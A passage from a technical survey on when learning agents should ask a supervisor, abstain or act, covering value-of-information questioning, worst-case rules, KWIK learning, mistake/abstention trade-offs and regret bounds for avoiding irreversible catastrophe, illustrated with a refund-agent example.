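In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation. The model lists possible user goals, gives each a probability, simulates answers to a few candidate questions, and estimates how each answer would change its choice. It asks the best question if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The main alternative was a confidence threshold, where the model keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure, regardless of the stakes. In one test, a correct guess of an animal earned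 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, with the same penalty per question. The value-of-information method asked more questions about the diagnosis.

Across all the tests, which also covered flight recommendations and online shopping, Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best-tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. However, their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on the guessing tasks show where it broke down:

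| Cost per question | Value of information | Best-tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost of asking, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method asked anyway and lost. It presumably overestimated what its questions would achieve. The models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the rewards were largest. The competing methods also had an advantage that a real agent would lack, because the researchers chose those methods' settings after trying nine at each cost.

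An agent can also learn by acting. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct it. This favours acting when mistakes are easy to fix and the user will notice them. The refund agent would mostly hear about one kind of mistake, because customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses them but rarely when it wrongly pays. The burden of asking also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one can delay help with another.

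### Planning for the worst

If an agent can't trust its probabilities, it could choose the action whose worst case is least bad. *Decision Theory*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, distinguishes cases where the agent knows or can at least judge the probabilities from ignorance, where it knows nothing about the possible states of the world. Ambiguity lies between the two, where the agent is partly ignorant of the probabilities. Worst-case rules are meant for ignorance and ambiguity.

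Suppose the refund agent believes only that between 60% and 95% of the new requests are legitimate. Over that range, the highest expected cost is 16 for approving, 19 for refusing and 5 for asking a perfect manager. If the agent chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost, it asks, and it avoids the loss of 1,100 that the default caused. It can follow this rule without estimating how likely each rate is. The case for the rule is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, because good average results later can't make up for it.

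The usual objection is that worst-case rules are too timid. If the agent considers any rate of legitimate requests from 0 to 100% possible, its worst-case loss is 40 for approving a request and 20 for refusing it. With no manager available, it would refuse every new kind of request. If 95% of them were legitimate, it would lose 1,900 per hundred requests, compared with 200 if it approved them all. With a manager available, it would accept a loss of almost 20 to get each answer, while an agent with the 90% default would accept only 4. If evidence never narrows its range, it will never stop asking. Someone has to choose that range, and the choice can change the agent's decision. With a range of 60% to 95% and no manager available, the agent would approve the requests.

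These rules can also make free information look harmful. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Ramsey's result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved again in 1967, does not carry over to agents with ranges of probability under the plausible decision rules for them. White's coin, with its markings hidden under a statement on one side and its negation on the other, shows how. Before the toss, a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails has an expected value of 2.50. Whichever side the agent then sees land up, its range of probabilities for heads widens so much that a worst-case rule makes it decline the bet. Before the toss, the agent would therefore judge it better not to look. This is a serious defect in an agent designed to decide when to seek information.

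### Learning a policy that can abstain

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, connect the reward for abstaining with planning for the worst. Their learner uses past records to choose between two treatments for each patient. Each record shows the outcome of the treatment the patient received, but not of the other. The learner may also abstain, in which case it receives the average of the two treatments' outcomes, as if it had tossed a coin, plus a small bonus *β*. The better treatment exceeds that average by half the difference between the two outcomes, so abstaining is better when *β* is larger than that half.

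The learner splits the records in two. On the first half, it finds the policy that would have done best and the others that came close. It then changes those others to abstain wherever they disagree with the best one. It uses the second half to pick the abstaining policy with the highest value, including the bonus. The learner doesn't have to estimate how much the treatment affects each patient.

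With high probability, the regret compared with the best policy that never abstains is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{\beta\,\kappa^2\,n}.$$

Here *n* is the number of records, *d* measures how complex the allowed policies are, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *κ* is the lowest probability with which any kind of patient received either treatment. If we ignore the logarithm, quadrupling the number of records cuts this bound to a quarter. Without the bonus, the bound shrinks at the usual rate for learners that must always choose, so quadrupling the records only halves it.

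Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which gives the abstaining policy a bonus that the competing policy can't get. The guarantee is therefore useful only if abstaining leads to something better than a coin toss. For the refund agent it would, because on the unfamiliar requests, tossing a coin between approving and refusing costs 14 on average, while asking a perfect manager costs 5.

Sawarni and colleagues also use abstention to improve an existing policy safely. The old policy decides wherever the learner abstains, and this combination replaces the old policy only if a test on fresh data shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did, but a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer.

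Suppose the outcomes for each kind of patient may have shifted by up to *α* since the records were made. A policy that commits to one treatment can lose the full *α* if the whole shift falls on that treatment, while a coin toss between the two can lose only half as much. Maximising the worst-case result is therefore exactly the same as maximising the ordinary result with an abstention bonus of *α*/2. A designer who finds worst-case rules too timid can use *α* to set how cautious the agent should be. A larger expected shift means a larger bonus and more abstentions.

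In this result, the shift changes outcomes for familiar kinds of patient. The main guarantee also requires that every kind of patient had a fair chance of receiving each treatment, so the records must already cover them all. For a patient unlike any in the records, the near-best policies may disagree and the learner might then abstain, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

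## What does a learner gain and lose by saying "I do not know"?

An older branch of learning theory covers inputs unlike anything in the learner's records. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced this framework, usually shortened to KWIK. The learner must be right whenever it answers, even if an opponent picks the inputs, but it may say "I do not know" a limited number of times.

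### The rules of KWIK

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, *H*. Each hypothesis gives an answer for every possible input, and the framework assumes that one of them is true. Every round has the same steps:

1. The environment presents an input, which may be the hardest one it can find.
2. The learner either predicts an answer *ŷ* or outputs ⊥, meaning "I do not know".
3. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees the right answer, possibly with some noise, and can learn from it.

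Every prediction must be within a margin ε of the true answer *y*:

$$|\hat{y}-y|\le\varepsilon.$$

A run fails if any prediction falls outside the margin, which may happen with probability at most δ. The learner may output ⊥ at most *B*(ε, δ) times, a limit that ideally grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Without this limit, a learner could meet the accuracy condition by always outputting ⊥. Saying "I do not know" is a form of deferral here because the learner receives the right answer after every ⊥.

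None of these rules requires new inputs to resemble old ones, though the argument for acting on the shop's average did. Li and colleagues avoid that assumption because an agent's own choices affect which inputs it meets next. KWIK instead assumes that *H* contains the truth.

### Answering only when the surviving hypotheses agree

The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. If all of them predict the same answer for an input, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥ ("I do not know"), sees the right answer, and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

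Suppose the refund agent knows that the shop follows one of four rules for goods sold in a bundle:

- Rule A refunds any item the customer wants to return.
- Rule B refunds an item only if the seller changed it after the sale.
- Rule C refunds only whole bundles.
- Rule D never refunds tickets.

Rules A and B require the shop to pay the customer whose concert has moved, while C and D require it to refuse. The agent asks the manager, who tells it to pay, so it eliminates C and D. The next customer's festival has changed its dates, and the customer wants to keep the poster that came with the ticket. The agent has never seen such a request and still doesn't know whether the shop follows A or B, but it pays without asking because both rules require it to. It asks again only when someone simply changes their mind about half a bundle, because A and B lead to different decisions in that case.

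Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with |*H*| hypotheses asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that doesn't know the right pair needs at most 89 questions to predict fights. A learner that only memorised past evenings might need 1,024, one for every possible group of regulars.

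Noisy answers require many more questions. To estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads, the learner needs about

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses. If the refund agent wanted to know the share of legitimate requests among the unfamiliar ones to within five percentage points, with 95% probability, it would need 738 checked requests. It has only 100.

### A reasonable guess that hides the better route

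Li and colleagues illustrate what such a learner gains with a route-finding problem. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by a top, middle or bottom path. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights, which are [1, 2, 0]. If the features were distance, hills and bridges, each unit of distance would add 1 to the cost, each hill would add 2, and bridges would add nothing.

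On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which has four stretches with features [1, 1, 1] and one with [1, 0, 0]. It observes costs of 3 and 1 for these two kinds of stretch, so the path costs 13 in total. To estimate the other paths, it might guess the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations exactly. It then estimates 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so it takes the middle path again. Since it sees the same costs each time, it has no reason to change its weights and takes the middle path forever, although the top path costs only 12.

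A KWIK learner instead works out which costs it can deduce from its observations. One stretch of the bottom path has features [0, 1, 1], which is the difference between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The observations also determine the cost of the rest of the bottom path, which brings its total to more than 13. But the top path includes a stretch with features [0, 0, 1], and no combination of the observed stretches gives its cost. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the top path on its second trip, and finds that the assumption was correct. It can now solve for all three weights and takes the top path from then on.

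With *d* features, a learner that says "I do not know" takes a worse path at most *d* times, because each of those trips reveals a cost that it couldn't have derived from earlier ones. The learner that guessed had no such limit. Its weights fit everything it had seen, and it kept choosing paths that avoided the one stretch that would have corrected them.

### When guessing is cheaper

Li and colleagues also show that never being wrong can require a huge number of questions. One example is learning a conjunction, a rule that holds only if several yes-or-no conditions are all met. With *n* variables, a learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. It guesses "false" until its first mistake, which shows it a true case, and then assumes that the rule requires all *n* of that case's values. Every later mistake is a true case that lacks at least one of the values it still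 requires, so the learner drops at least one requirement, and it has only *n* to drop.

A learner that isn't allowed to make mistakes can't guess "false" in this way. It may need about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> negative examples before it can identify the rule. With 20 variables, that is about 1,000 questions, while a learner that guesses "false" makes at most 21 mistakes. If "false" means refusing a refund, the mistakes cost the shop at most 21 × 20 = 420, while the questions cost about 5,000.

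The guessing learner still needs to find out when it is wrong. In the shop, customers would complain about wrong refusals but rarely about wrong payments, so guessing "true" would teach the agent much less. A default can therefore be a good way to learn if it is chosen so that someone will notice its mistakes.

The gap between guessing and asking can be even wider. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a rule that is true for exactly one input. Suppose one of 1,024 voucher codes is forged. An agent that accepts every code until it is proved wrong makes one mistake, which costs 40. An agent that is never wrong may have to ask about 1,023 codes, which costs 5,115. In the worst case, asking would be worthwhile only if honouring the forged voucher cost the shop more than 5,115.

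Li and colleagues point out that any KWIK learner can guess wherever it would have asked, which turns the limit on its questions into a limit on its mistakes. The limit for guessing is therefore never higher than the limit for asking, so asking is worthwhile only if a mistake is worse than a question, and sometimes it must be far worse.

### Trading a few mistakes for many questions

A learner can guess in some cases and ask for help in others. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make a small number of mistakes and study how many fewer questions it then needs to ask.

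Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many of the surviving hypotheses predict each answer. If fewer than 100 (the square root of 10,000) predict the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise, it asks. Before its first mistake, each question eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so it asks at most 100 questions. If it gives the majority answer and is wrong, fewer than 100 hypotheses remain, and the enumeration algorithm needs fewer than 100 further questions. The learner therefore asks at most 200 questions instead of 9,999. Adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks lowers this limit to about 141.

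The guarantee holds even if the majority is not likely to be right, because a wrong majority eliminates almost the whole list. Chow's rule, by contrast, lets the learner answer only if it trusts its own probabilities.

Sayedi and colleagues compare the method to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and try every floor in turn. With two eggs, you can skip floors, because if the first egg breaks, you can test the skipped floors with the second.

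With *k* mistakes allowed, the learner needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

questions. The table applies this to 10,000 hypotheses, with the shop's prices of 40 for a wrong approval and 5 for a question. In the first row, the learner uses the enumeration algorithm. In the last, it always follows the majority, and each mistake eliminates at least half the list.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions, at most | Total cost, at most |
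|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 64 | 400 |
| 3 | 40 | 320 |
| 4 | 31 | 315 |
| 5 | 27 | 335 |
| 13 | 0 | 520 |

The first permitted mistake saves far more questions than any later one. After the fourth, the penalty for each extra mistake outweighs the questions it saves. If the penalty for a mistake were a million, the learner should allow none.

Keeping a list of every hypothesis is often impractical, because 20 yes-or-no features already allow over a million rules of the form "pay if any of these features is present". For such rules, Sayedi and colleagues found a fast method that keeps track of the features instead. When a request has no feature known to justify payment, the learner asks if exactly one of its features has an unknown role, and the answer settles that feature. If two or more do, it guesses "pay", and a wrong guess rules them all out. Each mistake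 therefore rules out at least two features, so with 20 features and *M* mistakes, the learner asks at most 20 − 2*M* questions and its cost is at most 100 + 30*M*. It can make at most ten mistakes, which limits the cost to 400. A learner that always guesses could make 20 mistakes and lose 800. *Learning Disjunctions*, by Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, later gave fast methods for such rules with a nearly optimal trade-off between mistakes and questions.

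In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) worked out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and "I do not know" answers for any set of hypotheses, including infinite ones. They treat learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the inputs. For each output ("yes", "no" or "I do not know"), the learner calculates how many more mistakes and "I do not know" answers the opponent could force, given the number of mistakes it is still allowed. It chooses the output with the smallest number. No learner that avoids random choices has a better worst case, but the calculation requires analysing the rest of the game at every step.

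### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that the true rule is in *H*. If it isn't, KWIK still limits the number of questions but no longer guarantees accurate answers. Suppose the shop's contract with each promoter decides who pays for a moved concert, and none of the agent's four rules mentions contracts. The agent will ask at most three questions and answer everything else with certainty, even where its last remaining rule is wrong.

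The enumeration algorithm can discover that its list is incomplete if a reply contradicts every surviving hypothesis, but this never happens with yes-or-no questions. The agent asks only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them matches whatever the manager says. To find out that the list is incomplete, the shop would have to check some of the requests that the agent answered without asking.

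A longer list makes this failure less likely. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a learner sees that the input 2 gives 2 and the input 8 gives 4. If it considers only straight lines, it predicts 5/3 for the input 1 with complete confidence. If it also considers distances from an unknown point, it finds that the distance from 4 fits both observations too, which gives 3 for the input 1. The two predictions disagree, so it asks and learns that the answer is 3. But a longer list usually requires more questions, and nobody can list every possible rule.

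Zhang and Chaudhuri consider the case where the correct answers match some hypothesis in *H* on all but at most *l* inputs. They prove that for some finite sets of hypotheses, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least *l* mistakes in the worst case. So an agent that eventually stops asking about moved concerts can't be guaranteed to handle every exceptional contract correctly.

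Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the assumption in another way, by allowing even the best available model of the environment to have some error. They show that an agent can still use an "agnostic" KWIK learner to find good behaviour efficiently, but learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even on simple problems.

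If the set of hypotheses is infinite, a learner that may not make mistakes can also be forced to keep asking forever. Suppose the answer is "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it, and the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.5. An opponent can present 0.45, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on. The learner has to ask each time because it can't tell which side of the cut-off the number is on.

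*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a milder setting that resembles the shop's. Most inputs may be ordinary cases drawn at random from a fixed source, but an opponent can insert arbitrary ones, and the learner doesn't know which are which. Abstaining counts against the learner on ordinary cases but not on inserted ones. The labels can be arbitrary, so *H* doesn't have to contain a correct rule, and the learner aims to make few more mistakes than the best rule in *H*.

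Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules, one strict and one lenient, that agree on all past inputs. A pair gives an answer where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The learner follows a randomly chosen pair each time and becomes less likely to choose pairs that have given wrong answers. Over *T* rounds, it can keep both its extra mistakes and its abstentions on ordinary cases to around *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the rules. As *T* grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> falls from 10% of rounds to 1%. But for some simple sets of rules, any learner that doesn't know the source in advance must make on the order of √*T* mistakes or √*T* unnecessary abstentions, even when *H* contains the truth.

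This guarantee has two weaknesses for the shop. It includes no penalty for abstaining on inserted cases, but every question to the manager costs 5. It also compares the learner only with the best rule in *H*, so if that rule is often wrong about unfamiliar requests, the learner may be too.

*reliable prediction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests using KWIK to predict people's answers in settings where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. The learner consults 100 experts and answers only if those with good records so far nearly agree. Otherwise, it asks a person. The post acknowledges that it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors. We therefore can't assume that the guarantee holds for an agent built on a large neural network.

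### Exploring what is unknown

Li and colleagues designed KWIK mainly for agents that learn by trial and error, often with no supervisor to ask. For such an agent, "I do not know" marks something to try. Rmax, an algorithm from 2002, labels each combination of situation and action "unknown" until the agent has tried it often enough to estimate its effects accurately. Until then, it assumes the action brings the highest possible reward, so the agent tends to try it. This puts a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is far from the best.

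The route-finding agent did the same when it assumed that the unknown stretch had a cost of 0. This assumption is also a default, but a useful one, because acting on it produces evidence that can correct it. A pessimistic agent that assumed a cost of 5 would never have tried the top path or discovered that its assumption was wrong.

Optimism works here because a wrong guess leads to only one inefficient trip before the agent starts again from the same place. This depends on the agent being able to recover from whatever it finds. A coffee-making robot that is optimistic about an unfamiliar vase might break it to find out whether breaking it is good.

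## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

If an agent wrongly approves a refund, the shop loses 40 and the agent carries on with the next request. Most learning methods rely on mistakes being recoverable like this, because they try every possible behaviour and make up the losses later. An agent that crashes a car or injures a patient can't make up for it by performing well afterwards, so it needs another way to find out which actions are dangerous.

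### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent can't leave either state and has no way to know beforehand which action is which.

Suppose a default rule picks the first action with probability *q*. Over *T* steps, the agent loses about (1 − *q*)*T* on average if the first action leads to Heaven, and about *qT* if it leads to Hell. These losses add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. A default prior can only change *q*. It may do well if the designer guessed correctly, but no value of *q* guarantees a good result. Neither optimism nor planning for the worst helps, because both actions look equally promising and equally dangerous.

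Averages can also hide the risk of getting stuck, as *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves for planners that use only the average predicted outcome of each action. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and an agent can reach its goal by a crossing that takes 20 steps or a detour that takes 24. In one environment, the crossing always works. In another, it strands the agent for the rest of the run 10% of the time. The average predictions can be identical in both, so the planner takes the same route in both. Taking the detour wastes 4 steps in the first environment, while taking the crossing wastes 4 steps on average in the second, where it needs 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28.

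### Counting permanent damage

Some definitions of regret don't count irreversible damage. A common one compares the agent with a reference policy on the states that the agent reaches. In Hell every action earns 0, so an agent there does as well as any policy could, and its regret stops growing. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) similarly argues that when a learner's past choices persist, judging the alternatives on the learner's own states can hide irreversible harm. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, adds that learning algorithms with good guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

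Plaut and colleagues instead run the supervisor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the agent's state and action at step *t*, *s<sup>m</sup><sub>t</sub>* is the state the supervisor would have reached by then, π<sup>m</sup> is the supervisor's policy, and *r* is the reward. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is *T* − 1.

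The goal is for this regret to be "sublinear", meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps *T*, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The number of requests for help should also be sublinear, so that the agent gradually learns to manage alone.

### Why access to a supervisor is not enough

In Heaven or Hell, a single request to a supervisor who knows the answer solves the problem, but an agent that meets many different situations needs more. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent whose number of requests grows more slowly than the number of time steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its supervisor never would.

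The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many short sections. Each section has its own right action, and knowing it for one section doesn't help the agent with the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each of these has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

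The agent fails because the supervisor's policy has no pattern to learn. The positive results therefore assume that this policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations where every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. It is 10,000 in the example and grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

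A learnable policy is still not enough if one small error can be fatal. The second assumption, "local generalization", limits the harm of applying advice from one situation to a similar one:

$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in state *s*, ‖*s* − *s*′‖ is the distance between two states, and *L* is a fixed number. Both terms on the left are evaluated in the present state *s*, the first with the supervisor's action for *s* and the second with the supervisor's action for *s*′. If *L* is 0.5 and the states are 0.1 apart, using the action for *s*′ instead changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most five percentage points.

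Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer represents the states. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a representation that recorded only the size would break the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart.

### Asking when the state is far from earlier advice

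The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, and left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an environment where its actions have lasting effects and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues answered yes. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent measures the distance to the nearest stored state in which the supervisor chose that same action.
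3. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks, does what the supervisor would do, and stores the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The comparison in step 2 depends on the proposed action. Even in a state close to many stored ones, the agent asks for help if the supervisor took a different action in all of them. The agent also occasionally asks at random in familiar states, so that the ordinary algorithm has something to learn from.

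The agent therefore still uses a default, but only near a state where the supervisor recommended the same action. Unlike a KWIK learner, which must never give a wrong answer, this agent may make mistakes as long as local generalization keeps the loss from each one small.

The main theorem states that both the regret and the number of requests grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

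ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on *T*. Here *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so both quantities are sublinear. The theorem covers infinitely many possible states, and the agent never needs to observe a reward.

### How the proof fits together

The proof starts with the guarantee for a standard learner that receives the right action after every step, and converts that guarantee in three stages, called reductions. The example here assumes a million steps and one-dimensional states, and ignores constants, logarithms and the complexity of the policy class.

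In the first reduction, the learner asks for help on about *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, or 32,000, of the million steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. Each request stands in for about 32 steps, so the learner makes about 32 times as many mistakes as it would with full feedback. With full feedback it would make only a few, because the supervisor's policy is in the class, so we can assume about 32 mistakes in total.

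The second reduction adds the distance check, with a threshold of *T*<sup>−1/2</sup>, or 0.001. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001*L* to the chance of catastrophe, so all 32 together add at most about 0.03*L*. As *T* grows, the number of mistakes rises but the threshold falls faster, so the total chance of catastrophe (not just the average per step) shrinks towards zero. The check triggers on the order of 1,000 requests here, far fewer than the random ones.

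The third reduction covers long-term reward without changing the algorithm. It splits the regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's states are than those the supervisor would have reached, and how much worse its actions are than the supervisor's in the states it reaches. To bound the first part, the proof treats moving into worse states as the catastrophe. This works because the agent never sees payoffs, so the same run of the algorithm satisfies the second reduction's guarantee for every allowed definition of catastrophe. Entering a worse state can lose the agent the reward from all the remaining steps, so the regret is at most about *T* times the total from the second reduction. In the example that is about 32,000*L*, or 3% of the available reward if *L* is 1.

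### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee weakens quickly as states become harder to describe, because the agent needs advice near every state it might visit. The table uses the formula alone, with all other factors set to 1.

| Dimensions of a state | Bound after a million steps, as a share of steps | Steps until the bound falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 5 | 32% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
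| 10 | 53% | 10<sup>22</sup> |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, though a good representation could need far fewer. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded cases could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, though not the value of *L* or the representation behind the distances. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliarity, and practical detectors are far from perfect. It also needs access to the whole state and a specified class of policies that includes the supervisor's.

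The supervisor doesn't have to be optimal, since the theorem compares the agent only with the supervisor. But if the supervisor would eventually crash the car, an agent that performs almost as well may crash it too. The agent also needs someone available to answer when it asks for help. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to do it anyway.

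### Abstaining when nobody can help

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no supervisor but has already learned a policy that works in familiar situations. For each new input, it can "commit" by following that policy, or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

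The origin represents a completely familiar input, and the distance ‖*x*‖ from it measures how unfamiliar an input *x* is. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The agent can measure the distance but doesn't know how well its policy works farther from the origin. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with making the better choice on every input.

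Two short proofs mark the limits of what any such agent can do. The first concerns an agent that always commits on its first input, as many standard algorithms do in order to try every option once. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖. Since the agent could have abstained and earned 0, its expected regret from the first step alone is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[0-(1-L\|x\|)\bigr]=L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|-1.$$

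If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. For example, let *L* be 1, and let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible distance contributes 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many distances, so the average is infinite. Half the time the agent loses 1, but one time in 1,024 it loses 1,023. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds before the first commitment or committing with some fixed probability doesn't help, because the agent still ignores how unfamiliar the input is.

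This result holds only if inputs have an infinite average distance, which is a strong condition. A shop that caps its refunds can't lose an infinite amount on one request. The proof still shows that an agent can't rely on typical losses being small if rare inputs are extreme enough.

The second proof shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance *T* from the origin, so a longer run also brings stranger inputs. Committing always earns 1 in one possible world, but earns 1 − *LT* at that distance in the other. Both worlds are equally likely, and both fit everything the agent knows about the origin. While the agent abstains, it sees only zeros, so it can't tell the worlds apart before it first commits.

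- If it ever commits, there is a 1/2 chance that it is in the bad world and loses *LT* − 1 on that step, so its expected regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2.
- If it never commits, there is a 1/2 chance that it is in the good world and misses a reward of 1 on all *T* steps, so its expected regret is at least *T*/2.

With *L* = 1 and *T* = 1,000, these come to 499.5 and 500. Regret grows in proportion to *T* either way, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent could learn which world it is in from a single trial, but that trial might lose as much as the whole run is worth.

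### A trusted region that grows with the horizon

Between these extremes, an agent can explore where a mistake would be bad but tolerable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln *T*, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and divides it into small cubes. Outside this trusted region, far from what it knows, the agent always abstains. Inside, it commits in each cube until the rewards there show with high confidence that committing loses on average, and then it abstains in that cube permanently.

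The radius follows from how much loss the agent can tolerate. At distance ln *T*, the agent loses at most about *L* ln *T* by committing. With *L* = 1, that is about 7 in a run of 1,000 rounds and 14 in a run of a million. A longer run gives the agent more time to recover a loss and use what it learns, so it can explore farther.

If inputs come independently from a fixed source, the expected regret is at most of the order of

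$$T^{1-\frac{1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\;+\;p_{\text{out}}\,T.$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards, and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The first term is the reward lost while learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed source, the second term is sublinear because the region eventually covers almost all inputs, but reaching that coverage can be slow. If the probability of an input beyond distance *R* is 1/*R*, about 7% of inputs still fall outside after a million rounds, and about 4% after a trillion.

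The first term is also large for runs of ordinary length. With one dimension and every constant set to 1, it is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, while an agent that always abstained could lose at most 1 million. After a billion rounds, it is 43% of the most such an agent could lose. The theorem is therefore more informative about the long run than about any particular deployment. It also requires the agent to know *L* and the noise level, and the agent can't improve its policy as it gains experience.

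Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is permanent in every sense. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a million. In Hell, the loss grows with the length of the run.

### Pessimism over many possible worlds

Other researchers give the agent a prior over hypotheses about its environment instead of a measure of distance. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, starts with a possibly infinite list of environments and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable environments until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them.

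Pessimism alone would keep the agent from trying anything new, so it can also defer to a supervisor. It randomly draws one environment and one model of the supervisor, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that supervisor would do in that environment. The agent defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

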